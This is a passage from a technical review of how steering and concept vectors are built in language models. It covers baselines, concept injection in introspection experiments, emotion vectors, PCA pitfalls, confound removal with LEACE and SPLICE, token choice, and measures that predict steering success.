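| Fairy tales | (10, 3, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

All three baselines remove the offset, but the vectors from the first and last have a cosine similarity of only 0.27. Switching from web pages to realistic stories shifts the vector by (0, −3, 0, 0), which removes the story form. This helps someone who wants to add magic to a story the model is already writing, but not someone who wants to turn a news report into a fantasy story, who needs the story form too. Fairy tales are a poor baseline for either purpose because they contain most of what people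 mean by fantasy.

The kind of text in the baseline matters much more than the particular sample. If a researcher draws two baselines of 100 words each at random from the same large pool, and the words' activations scatter independently around the pool's mean, the two resulting versions of a typical concept vector have an expected cosine of about 1/1.01, or 0.99. Using more words would bring the cosine closer to 1, but it would not remove the shift between two pools with different means, such as names of objects and names of ideas. If that shift is half as long as the concept vector and at right angles to it, the cosine is 0.89.

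### Concept injection

These details matter in experiments on introspection, which test whether a model can report on its own internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) added concept vectors to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought and what it was about. To make the vector for "bread", Lindsey ran the model on "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the mean activation for the same request with 100 other words. This removes what the activation represents about the request and the model's preparation to answer it, and leaves whatever distinguishes bread from the average of the other 100 words.

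Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. The released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

The baseline list consists mostly of physical things, such as desks, gondolas and glaciers, with a few abstract words such as "justice" and "patience". Some of these words are also test words in a comparison of different kinds of concept, but by the formula above, this overlap makes their vectors only about 1 percent shorter. The mix of words is a bigger concern, because subtracting a mostly physical average cancels much of what "bottles" has in common with other objects but leaves "betrayal" with whatever separates ideas from objects. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns, perhaps because it detects abstract ideas more easily, or perhaps because they stand out more against this list.

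The direct test would be to rebuild the vectors with another list and repeat the experiment. Nobody seems to have published such a test, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which followed Lindsey's method on Gemma 3 27B, contains indirect evidence on both sides.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of baseline words could matter a lot. The researchers split 500 concepts into those that the model often detected and those that it rarely did, and took the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. They then swapped each vector's component along this direction with that of a random concept from the other group. Detection fell from 66.1 to 39.0 percent for the first group and rose from 8.8 to 34.2 percent for the second. Prompts about concrete objects averaged about +2,660 along this direction, and prompts about abstract concepts averaged about −2,780. If those figures carry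 over to single words, replacing an entirely concrete baseline with an entirely abstract one would shift every vector by about 5,400 towards the end that the model detects more often, which is more than the vectors' average length of 4,664.

Other results limit how much the list can explain. In Gemma, the most detectable concepts tended to be concrete ones such as garlic and thunderstorms, while "irony" and "karma" were never detected. This is the reverse of the pattern in Opus 4.1, so a mostly physical baseline does not by itself favour abstract words. The researchers also injected the difference between two concept vectors, in which the baseline cancels:

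(A − baseline) − (B − baseline) = A − B

In 23.3 percent of 1,000 pairs of often-detected concepts, the model detected both A − B and B − A. So it can detect injections that don't depend on the word list. The detection rates reported for individual concepts might still change with a different list.

Detection is also a weak check on whether a vector means what its label suggests. Lindsey injected the negatives of concept vectors, such as "the average word minus bread", which have no obvious meaning. At a suitable strength, Opus 4.1 detected these about as well as the originals, although the words it named formed no pattern. Random vectors had to be longer to be detected, and even then the model detected only 9 out of 100. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect that something unusual has happened without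 reliably identifying the concept, and that their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Correctly naming the concept is therefore better evidence of what a vector means than only detecting that something was injected.

Comparing published studies cannot replace the missing test, because the studies differ in several ways at once. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) subtracts the mean over its own list of nouns. It also records the activation at the noun instead of at the end of the prompt, and it rescales the vectors to length 1 for every model except Gemma 3. If its results differed from Lindsey's, any of these changes could be the reason.

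### Emotion vectors

Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of emotions as the baseline for each one. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across the 171 emotions.

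Unlike Jorgensen and colleagues' web text, this baseline largely cancels the effects of format, authorship and topic, because the same model wrote all the stories to the same specification and each emotion has the same topics. But subtracting it also removes whatever the emotions have in common, such as the fact that a character is feeling something. The vector for "calm" therefore represents calm compared with the average emotion on the list, rather than with no emotion.

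The choice of emotions therefore matters in the same way as the choice of words does in concept injection. Suppose pleasant emotions score +1 on some coordinate and unpleasant ones −1. If 60 percent of the list is unpleasant and the rest is pleasant, the mean is −0.2, and subtracting it adds 0.2 to every vector on that coordinate. A neutral emotion would then come out slightly pleasant.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion still sometimes affected how strongly activations lined up with their vectors. They dealt with this in a second step:

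1. Run the model on emotionally neutral transcripts.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions along which these activations vary most, and keep enough of them to account for 50 percent of the variance.
3. Remove the part of every emotion vector that lies along any of these directions.

If the directions u₁, u₂ and so on have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the cleaned vector is

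v − (v · u₁)u₁ − (v · u₂)u₂ − …

This projection removes a different amount from each emotion vector, depending on how much of the vector lies along the neutral directions. Subtracting another baseline, such as the mean of the neutral transcripts, would shift all the vectors by the same amount. The projection can also remove real signal. For instance, if neutral conversations vary in formality and the model represents anger partly as a loss of formality, the projection removes that part of the anger vector too.

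Sofroniew and colleagues report that the extra cleaning step smoothed out some of the fluctuation from token to token, but that their qualitative findings also held with the uncleaned vectors. They add that the cleaned vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applied the same recipe to a Gemma model. Sofroniew and colleagues had not published their neutral transcripts or specified how they applied the cleaning across layers, so the replication had to reconstruct the transcripts and choose its own convention for the layers. It also kept the uncleaned vectors, to report where cleaning affected the results. This is a sensible precaution when others cannot reproduce the exact texts used to make a vector.

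### How principal component analysis can delete the concept

The methods so far average a set of differences. Some steering methods instead apply principal component analysis to the differences. In *representation engineering*, vgel describes how repeng, a software library for making steering vectors, does this. The library runs a model on many pairs of prompts, subtracts the negative activation from the positive one in each pair, and uses the first principal component of the differences as the vector.

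A natural way to use such a library for a concept without an opposite is to keep one positive prompt, "Tell me about oceans", and pair it with the same request about many other words. The mean of these differences is exactly the vector that Lindsey's recipe produces. The first principal component has nothing to do with oceans, as bamdad, in *Two bugs in repeng*, pointed out. The reason is that principal component analysis begins by subtracting the mean of the data. Let p be the activation on the ocean prompt, nᵢ the activation on the i-th baseline prompt, and n̄ the mean of the baseline activations. Then

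difference i − mean difference = (p − nᵢ) − (p − n̄)

= −(nᵢ − n̄)

The ocean activation p cancels out, leaving only the variation among the baseline words with its sign reversed. Reversing the sign doesn't change the principal components, so the method would return the same direction for "oceans", "bread" or any other concept paired with the same baseline words.

The measurements match the algebra. At every layer, the library's vector had a cosine of 1.000, ignoring sign, with the first principal component of the negative activations alone. bamdad also split the data in half and used each method to make a vector from each half. The two principal components had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, because each depended on which baseline words were in its half. The two mean-difference vectors had a similarity of about 0.98. The library's output still looks like an ordinary steering vector,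 so someone who used it in an introspection experiment might conclude that the model cannot detect the concept of oceans, when that concept was never injected.

The proof applies only when the positive prompt is fixed, and repeng normally varies both sides. But centring any set of differences removes the component they share, and that component is usually what a researcher wants from contrast pairs. Principal component analysis works better when the concept changes sign from pair to pair, as in contrast-consistent search, where the truth vector averages to roughly zero across the differences and appears as variation.

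When every difference runs from the negative example to the positive one, the mean is a better choice than the first principal component. If all the pairs differ by the same vector, the differences don't vary, so their first principal component is undefined. Im and Li compared the two methods on real data by steering a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards seven behaviours, such as refusing requests or seeking wealth. They measured the results on questions with two possible answers, using the same layer for both methods and the best multiplier for each.

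The mean difference did better than the principal component of the differences on all seven behaviours, with an average accuracy of 75 percent against 53 percent. The gap ranged from 6 points on survival instinct and wealth seeking to 48 points on self-awareness. When Im and Li plotted the activations for one behaviour, accepting correction, the mean difference separated the positive examples from the negative ones. The principal component was nearly at right angles to the direction that separated them.

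A likely cause is the answer letter. Each pair repeats one question with two different letters, one for the answer that shows the behaviour and one for the answer that doesn't. If the matching answer is A for half the questions and B for the rest, the letter's effect has opposite signs in the two halves, while the behaviour's effect keeps the same sign throughout. Averaging over the pairs therefore cancels the letter and keeps the behaviour, whereas principal component analysis keeps the letter and removes the behaviour.

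## How do topic and style get into a mean-difference vector, and can they be removed?

Averaging cancels the answer letter only because the matching answer is A about as often as it is B. If it were A in 90 percent of the pairs, the mean difference would contain a large "A minus B" component. Topic and style also cancel only if they are balanced across the pairs. More data makes the vector more stable by reducing noise, but not more accurate, because the systematic imbalance remains. Comparing vectors from two halves of the data doesn't reveal the problem, because both halves have the same imbalance.

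The two sets of texts can be imbalanced even when nobody selects them by topic. To get a vector for correct reasoning, for example, a researcher might take a model's mean activation on questions it answers correctly and subtract its mean activation on questions it gets wrong. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a problem with this method when the wrong answers fall mostly under one label. Suppose the model has to decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, and it fails mostly on contradictions. The successes are then mainly entailments, so the difference largely represents the label, and steering with it pushes the model towards one answer instead of improving its reasoning. One suggested remedy is to give both sets the same mix of labels.

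Style is harder to balance, since explanations for experts and for beginners rarely have the same content. *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) runs the same text through a model with and without a small amount of fine-tuning on one style, so the content is identical on both sides. This step helped only modestly. Without it, the rated difficulty of the "complex" answers fell from 8.42 to 7.90, and that of the "simple" answers rose from 2.77 to 2.85. The difference between the two runs can also include anything else the fine-tuning taught the model, such as the usual subjects of formal texts.

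### A planted topic

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage a topic can do by deliberately skewing the data toward one. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark with concepts such as "words related to fishing", and grouped the instructions into five topic clusters by their activations. They then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 percent of its examples from a single cluster.

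They made vectors from each dataset by mean-centring, using the average over all the concepts as the baseline. For comparison, they removed the known topic direction from the centred vector. They also tested their own method, contrastive covariance steering, which uses concept labels but no topic labels. A judge model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 for concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

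| Vector | Score, natural mix | Score, skewed | Cosine with topic, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred mean | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Centred mean without the topic direction | – | 0.583 | 0 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |

A cosine of 0.849 means the topic accounted for 72 percent of the centred vector's squared length. Xenos and colleagues scale every vector to the same length before steering, so little was left for the concept, and steering harder would have added more topic as well. Removing one direction brought the score back to 0.583, slightly above the score with the natural mix, so the concept was still in the vector. The natural mix may have contained a milder imbalance, although with only ten concepts the gap could also be chance.

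Centring failed here because the skew affected the target more than the baseline. If every concept's examples had been equally skewed towards the same cluster, the grand mean would have contained the topic too, and subtracting it would have removed the topic.

### How contrastive covariance steering works

The method looks for directions along which the target's activations spread out but those of other concepts do not.

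1. Average the activations for each concept, and then average these averages to get a grand mean.
2. Subtract the grand mean from every activation. The target's average is now the ordinary centred vector.
3. Score each direction by the average squared coordinate of the target's activations along it, minus r times the same average for the other concepts.
4. Find the k directions, all at right angles, with the highest total score, and keep only the part of the centred vector that lies along them.

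The third and fourth steps need no trial and error. If h is a centred activation written as a column of numbers, let S be the average of hhᵀ over a concept's examples, and let

A = S(target) − r × average S(other concepts)

For a direction w of length 1, the score is wᵀAw. The best k directions are the eigenvectors of A (the directions that the matrix stretches without turning) with the largest eigenvalues.

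Suppose activations have two coordinates, topic and concept. The topic coordinate is +2 for 90 percent of the target concept's texts and −2 for the rest, while the other concepts' texts are split evenly between the two values. The concept coordinate is 1 for the target's texts and 0 for all others. With enough other concepts, the grand mean is close to zero, so the centred vector is about (1.6, 1). Its cosine with the topic direction is 0.85, as in the experiment. The table shows the result of keeping one direction.

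| Vector | Cosine with topic | Cosine with concept |
|---|---|---|
| Centred mean | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Projected, r = 0 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Projected, r = 1 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Projected, r = 3 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Projected, r = 10 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

With r = 0 there is no penalty, and the projection makes the vector worse because the target concept's texts vary most in topic. A larger r suppresses the topic because the other concepts' texts vary in topic just as much.

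### When the projection deletes the signal

The same penalty can remove part of the concept. Suppose "calm" consists of pleasantness and stillness in equal amounts, (1, 1), and that the other emotions lie at +1.5 or −1.5 on pleasantness but have no stillness. With r = 1, the projected vector has 0.38 units of pleasantness for each unit of stillness, and with r = 10 it has only 0.04. Pleasantness is part of what people mean by calm, but the formula treats it the same way as the topic because the other emotions vary along it too. The projected vector keeps what distinguishes calm from other emotions, which may be enough to recognise calm but not to produce it.

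The projection can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping a direction it should remove. This happens if only the target's texts vary in some respect, for instance because they come from a different website, since the other concepts then contribute no penalty in that direction. The planted topic was a favourable test because the other concepts' texts also covered the topic clusters.

The penalty may sometimes delete signal. Xenos and colleagues chose r and k separately for each concept by cross-validation. Across seven emotions and three models, the best r was 0 in five of the 21 cases. All five involved unpleasant emotions (anger, contempt twice, fear and sadness), and most of the other emotions on the list are also unpleasant. For happiness, the best r was 10 or 30 on every model. On AxBench, whose concepts have less in common, r was 0 in only eight of 150 cases. We would expect this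 pattern if the penalty removes what related concepts share, but the counts are small and the selection is noisy.

Another test varied the number of other concepts. The AxBench score was 0.811 with 10 concepts and 0.814 with 20, but declined with 50. This may be because a larger pool is more likely to include concepts that resemble the target, though the extra concepts could also have added noise.

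Even in the planted-topic experiment, the method's score fell by 12 percent when the data were skewed. Leftover topic can hardly explain this, because the cosine between the vector and the topic was only 0.071. The projection may have removed some of the concept, or the skewed data may have given a poorer estimate of it. On ordinary AxBench data, adding the projection to centred vectors raised the score by 0.17 to 0.19, but the method depended heavily on tuning. Using k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept lowered the score by 0.14 to 0.19 compared with using separate settings for each concept.

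Other filters remove noise but don't correct imbalances between the positive and negative texts. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. The method keeps the features whose averages differ most between the positive and negative texts. This removes features that vary at random, because their average difference is small, but it would keep a feature for a topic planted in one set of texts, because its difference would be among the largest.

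The results on Llama-3.1-8B were mixed. With the best of four settings, the success rate rose from 38 to 46 percent for coordinating with other AIs and from 16 to 26 percent for sycophancy, but fell from 34 to 32 percent for refusal. Each figure comes from 50 prompts, so the drop for refusal amounts to one answer.

### Erasing a nuisance that has a label

A researcher who knows what the nuisance is can label it and remove it directly, which is called concept erasure. A widely used method is LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023. It makes the smallest average change to the activations that leaves every linear probe unable to predict the label better than a constant guess. This is equivalent to giving the groups with and without the label the same mean. If d is the difference between the two groups' means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, the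 erased activation is

x − d × (dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

The fraction estimates how much of the nuisance an activation contains, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of d.

But d is itself a mean difference, so it picks up confounds too. Suppose half the texts in a dataset contain a concept, and 90 percent of those texts but only 10 percent of the rest are on a particular topic. If topic and concept each add 1 to their own coordinate, the concept's mean difference is (0.8, 1), with the topic coordinate first. The topic's mean difference is (1, 0.8), which is nearly the same vector.

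Projecting the topic difference out of the concept difference leaves about (−0.18, 0.22). The cosine with the concept stays at 0.78, but the vector now steers away from the topic instead of towards it. LEACE does better because it accounts for the correlation. Without noise, it turns the concept's mean difference into (0, 0.36), which has the right direction but keeps only 36 percent of the concept component. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both coordinates changes this to (−0.14, 0.24), so the negative topic component returns.

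The table shows how LEACE affects the concept coordinate of each kind of text in the noiseless case. LEACE sets the topic coordinate to 0.5 for all of them.

| Text | Share of texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, on topic | 45% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Concept, off topic | 5% | 1 | 1.4 |
| No concept, on topic | 5% | 0 | −0.4 |
| No concept, off topic | 45% | 0 | 0.4 |

On-topic and off-topic texts now both average 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. But among texts with the concept, the value is still either 0.6 or 1.4, depending on the topic. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a target (here, the concept) and a nuisance (here, the topic) are correlated, no erasure can equalise the nuisance groups' means both overall and within each target class unless it also removes all the linear signal for the target.

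In their medical example, 1,253 of the 1,423 chest X-rays showing a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung. After LEACE was used to erase the chest tube from image models' activations, probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, and linear probes for the diagnosis were less accurate.

Erasing a nuisance direction removes some of the target signal if the model represents the target along a similar direction, even if the nuisance direction is measured perfectly. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if the two directions have a cosine of ρ, a simple projection leaves the target with 1 − ρ² of its squared length, which is 75 percent at ρ = 0.5 and 19 percent at ρ = 0.9. Another linear map could remove the nuisance and keep the target intact, but it would have to stretch some other direction by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²), or about 2.3 at ρ = 0.9.

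Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) designed such a map, SPLICE, in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. It removes the nuisance as LEACE does, but preserves the covariance between the activations and the target label. They tested it on the last layer of Llama models by removing gender stereotypes about jobs while trying to keep factual gender, as in "waitress". On Llama 3 8B, a one-point rise in a job's factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.02. LEACE reduced this factor to 7.68 and SPLICE reduced it to 13.43. Both reduced the corresponding factor for stereotypes from 3.98 to just below 1. On Llama 2 7B, SPLICE raised the factual factor from 15.71 to 24.27, so preserving the covariance does not guarantee the original behaviour. Holsteg and colleagues add that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, where researchers often steer.

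SPLICE doesn't help to clean a steering vector. It preserves the covariance with the target, which for a yes/no label is a multiple of the target's mean difference. The vector (0.8, 1) therefore stays the same, including its topic component. The version of LEACE proposed by He and colleagues removes the nuisance only within each class, and in the noiseless example it also leaves (0.8, 1) unchanged. Both methods keep information that helps predict the target, and in skewed data that includes the topic.

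For steering, it is simpler to use the topic labels to compare texts within each topic group. The difference between texts with and without the concept is (0, 1) among on-topic texts and (0, 1) among off-topic texts, so the average of the two differences is (0, 1). Like the factorial design for brain scans, this requires some texts for all four combinations of topic and concept.

### Which token to read

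Two researchers can use the same texts and still get different vectors, because the activation at each token reflects both the text so far and the text the model is about to generate. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It used several standard ways of making a vector and 20 targets, such as mentioning dogs, sounding angry or refusing to answer. It varied the text and whether the activation was taken at the last token or averaged over all tokens. The figures are success rates averaged over the three models.

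| Text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best vectors came from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour but doesn't yet contain it, and the weakest came from answers that showed the behaviour. When a text includes the answer, its last token comes after most of the behaviour, which may be why averaging helped in the second row. Wang and colleagues found something similar for writing style. With a standard mean-difference method on Qwen2.5-7B, averaging over tokens raised the rated difficulty of "complex" answers from 5.37 to 8.00.

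Ye and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly through what the model is about to do. They tested this with prompts that stop just before the target, such as "Mornings feel easier when I see my" after an instruction to write about dogs. They used these prompts to estimate an "execution" direction for each target and removed it from the vectors made by averaging over answers. The success rate fell from 0.281 to 0.208 on Gemma, from 0.119 to 0.087 on Llama and from 0.193 to 0.123 on Qwen. For vectors averaged over the instruction, question and answer, the drop on Gemma was larger, from 0.521 to 0.305.

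Whether this component is useful depends on the purpose of the vector. It is needed to make a model write about dogs, but not to detect dogs in a text, because a text can mention a dog that the model is not about to mention again.

The experiment also doesn't show that the component is only about execution. A direction estimated from prompts where the model is about to output "dog" probably includes the concept of a dog, and removing that concept would weaken steering too. A useful control would be to remove the part of the direction shared by many targets, which should represent preparing an answer but no particular subject.

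Ye and colleagues tried to separate the two with 16 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, that are finished once the answer appears. Vectors taken from just before the answer steered far better than vectors from texts that included it. But the comparison also changed which tokens were used, since the first vectors came from the last token and the others from an average over all tokens.

Their best vectors came from another matched baseline. Each full prompt had an instruction, examples, a final question and an unfinished answer. From its activation, they subtracted the activation on the final question and unfinished answer alone. This cancels the wording of those two parts and any continuation that wording suggests by itself. On Gemma, the average of these differences had a success rate of 0.863. Subtracting neutral prompts, which had their own instruction and examples, gave 0.601, and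 subtracting nothing gave 0.288. The order was the same on the other two models.

This is odd if the aim is to isolate the target, because the shorter baseline removes less. It leaves in the effect of having any instruction and examples, which the neutral prompts would cancel. Perhaps this effect helps the model follow the target, or perhaps subtracting the neutral prompts added unwanted components to the vector with a minus sign. The neutral prompts' unfinished answers also differed from those in the target prompts, so the local wording didn't cancel as well.

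### Subtracting a control contrast

When a nuisance is hard to balance or label, a researcher can try to measure it in a second contrast and subtract that too. *QCVS* (Fu, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images, to find how a model uses an image's layout to answer a particular question.

1. Run the model on the image and the question, and again with blocks of the image's tokens shuffled. The difference between the activations is the effect of the layout under this question.
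2. Repeat both runs with the request "Describe the visible content" in place of the question.
3. Subtract the second effect from the first, and average the result over two different shuffles.

In the additive model, the first subtraction removes the question itself. What remains is

effect under question = general effect of layout + interaction of layout with question

effect under control = general effect of layout + interaction of layout with control

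Subtracting a second time removes the general effect and leaves the interaction with the question minus the interaction with the control. This is the "difference in a difference" from the brain-scanning studies, but here the interaction is the signal.

Subtracting a control contrast works only if the nuisance has the same direction and length in both contrasts. If shuffling disturbs general visual processing by 1 unit under the question and by 1.5 units under the control, the result contains −0.5 units of that disturbance. The control must also lack the signal. Counting the water glasses in a picture requires the model to locate them, and describing the picture well may require this too, so subtracting the control can cancel evidence needed to answer the question.

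Subtracting a control contrast removes a planted topic completely only if the control contains the same amount of the topic as the concept's mean difference. Suppose that mean difference is (0.8, 1), where the first coordinate is the topic and the second is the concept. A control contrast between texts without the concept then has to equal (0.8, 0) for subtraction to leave (0, 1). A control of (1, 0), from texts that are all on the topic minus texts that are all off it, would leave (−0.2, 1). Projecting out the control's direction would work in both cases because the control's size doesn't affect the result. But projection would also remove any part of the concept that lies along the topic direction, which subtraction would keep. Subtraction also adds noise. If the noise in all four activations is unrelated, a double difference has four times the variance of a single activation, compared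 with twice for an ordinary difference.

Fu tested the second subtraction on Qwen3.5-4B with DynaMath, a set of visual maths problems, steering about a quarter of the inputs. Accuracy rose from 83.29 percent by 1.92 percentage points with the second subtraction and by 0.84 points without it. Steering with the second subtraction corrected 13.98 percent of the wrong answers and made 0.50 percent of the right ones wrong, compared with 8.96 and 0.79 percent without it. Steering with a random direction lowered accuracy by 0.88 points. The second subtraction also gave higher accuracy on the other two sizes of Qwen3.5 and on two DeepSeek models.

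These results suggest that the control removed more nuisance than signal, but they don't show whether the nuisance was equal under both prompts. A direct test would be to subtract the contrast for one control request from the contrast for a different one. If both requests are neutral and the assumption holds, almost nothing should remain.

Fu computes the ratio of the double difference's length to the summed lengths of the two effects. This ratio is 0 if the effects are identical and about 0.71 if they are equally long and at right angles. The method steers only when the ratio is above a threshold, so it acts on the inputs where the two effects cancel least. On those inputs, either the question changes how the model uses the layout or the control is a poor match. Removing the threshold while still steering a quarter of the inputs reduced the gain from 1.92 to 1.02 points, so a poor match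 is unlikely to be the main explanation.

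## What does successful steering show about the vector?

Much of the evidence so far has come from adding a vector and checking whether the output changed as intended. A vector can pass this test even if it mostly represents something other than the concept it is named for. The vector with the planted topic consisted mostly of that topic, yet it still had some success at steering towards its concept.

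### How often steering goes the wrong way

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested the usual mean-difference method on Llama 2 7B Chat. They used 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question had one answer that matched the behaviour and one that didn't. For honesty, the question might be "Is the sky often blue?", with "Yes" as the matching answer. They appended each answer to its question, recorded the activation at the answer token in layer 13, and averaged the difference between the two answers' activations over 250 questions.

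They then added this vector while the model answered 500 other questions. For each one, they compared the logits of the two answers (a logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities):

effect = (matching logit − other logit, steered) − (matching logit − other logit, unsteered)

The average effect was positive, but steering made the matching answer less likely on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3 to 50 percent, depending on the dataset. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer study of the same model and datasets, reports that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about half the questions in the six least steerable datasets. A vector with a positive average effect can therefore still work against the behavior it is named for on many inputs.

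Both studies also compared seven prompt types, which combined appended answers, instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, and worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 across prompt types. No type was clearly better at steering, and how well steering worked depended more on the behaviour than on the prompt type.

### Two ways to predict success

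Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict which behaviours are steerable. The first is agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean-difference vector. The second is how well the two classes separate along the line through their means. If P⁺ and P⁻ are the positions of the positive and negative activations along this line, the separation is

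d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½(var(P⁺) + var(P⁻)))

A d′ of 3 means the two averages are three standard deviations apart. Steering had larger effects and pushed fewer questions the wrong way on datasets with higher agreement or higher d′.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) measured how strong such relationships are in six newer models on 38 datasets. Agreement correlated with steerability at between 0.63 and 0.82, depending on the model. A measure related to d′, which divides the squared length of the mean difference by the total variance within the two classes, correlated with steerability at between 0.69 and 0.82. The correlations were still 0.65 or above after controlling for the dataset or the layer. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for a little over half of the variance, so these measures are useful but far from perfect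 predictors.

A short calculation shows what low agreement means. Let δᵢ be the difference for pair i, s the mean of all the differences, and θᵢ the angle between the two. Then

|s|² = average of (s · δᵢ) = |s| × average of (|δᵢ| cos θᵢ)

|s| = average of (|δᵢ| cos θᵢ)

If all the differences have the same length, the mean has that length multiplied by the agreement, because the rest cancels out. Braun found that individual differences were about twice as long as the mean for the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long for the least steerable ones, which corresponds to agreement of about 0.5 and below 0.25. Squaring the agreement gives the share of a typical difference's squared length that lies along the vector. That share is about 25 percent in the most steerable datasets and 6 percent or less in the least steerable ones, where the average describes few of the pairs it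 came from.

Collecting more pairs would not help much. For most datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. The average was stable even where the individual differences had little in common.

At least some behaviours probably have no single direction that works for all questions, as we would expect if the behaviour interacts strongly with the subject of the question. If low agreement only meant that every pair contains the same concept plus a lot of its own noise, adding the average should still push nearly every answer the right way, and it often did not.

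The most practical use of d′ so far is choosing a layer, because computing d′ requires only the activations used to make the vector. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tried this with five behaviours on three models. They steered only at the three layers with the highest d′ and kept the best one. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered a median of 97 percent of the gain from the best of 22 layers, with 15 trial runs instead of 110. In open-ended text, it recovered 90 to 100 percent, depending on which tokens they used to make the vector. Predicting success on individual inputs was harder. An output's position along the line helped for multiple-choice datasets with high d′, but the results were inconsistent in open-ended text.

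The length of the mean difference is not a good substitute for either measure. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between this length and the quality of steering across 50 behaviours. That is compatible with the other results, because length alone doesn't measure how much the activations vary around their means.

### Consistent pairs can agree on the wrong thing

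Agreement and d′ measure whether the pairs differ consistently, but not what the difference is. Suppose each difference is a concept vector of length 1 plus noise of length 2 at right angles to it. The agreement is 0.45, and the average over many pairs points along the concept. Now suppose every positive text is also longer, which adds the same vector of length 2, at right angles to both the concept and the noise, to every difference. The agreement rises to 0.75, even though the average's cosine with the concept falls from 1 to 0.45.

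Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether their measures track the right direction, using artificial activations whose true direction they knew. The rank correlation between each measure and the accuracy of the recovered direction was about 0.9. But the other features in these activations were random noise in both classes, so none differed systematically between the classes, as text length can. The experiment therefore shows that the measures detect noise, but not whether they detect confounds.

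Instructions may be a real example of the problem. Braun found that putting opposite instructions in the two prompts made the differences much more consistent but did not make the resulting vectors steer better. Perhaps much of the added consistency came from the instructions, which differ in every pair, as they do in the training data for deception probes. The comparison may have favoured vectors made from plain questions, because Braun tested all the vectors on questions without instructions.

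Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, found a less obvious confound. They made a vector for correctness by subtracting the average activation on wrong answers from the average on correct ones. Then they divided the test questions by which answer the unsteered model gave the higher probability. On Gemma 3 4B, the vector favoured whichever answer the model had already given the higher probability, even when that answer was wrong. This happened on both datasets, one about social bias and one about safety.

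A vector for correctness should favour correct answers in both groups. This one behaved more like a vector for whichever answer the model already prefers. The two are easy to confuse, because a capable model prefers the correct answer to most questions. If something similar happens with personality questions, it could also explain some of the answers that Braun and colleagues' vectors pushed the wrong way.

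An experiment with probes supports this reading. Yu and colleagues trained probes on pairs of wrong answers to predict which answer the model assigned a higher probability. On a set of science questions, a probe for Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct answer 78 percent of the time, although its training data contained no correct answers. Picking the answer with the highest average log-probability per token was right 50 percent of the time.

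Failed steering is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't prove that the activations lack the concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which examined 24 families of concepts, reports that mean-difference steering works when the concept's direction lines up with the model's output layer, which turns activations into logits. It reports that steering fails when the concept is present in a form that the output layer can't directly turn into logits.

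### Can different vectors have the same effect?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot identify a unique steering vector even in principle. Their proof starts from the fact that a small addition to an activation has a roughly linear effect:

change in logits ≈ α × J × v

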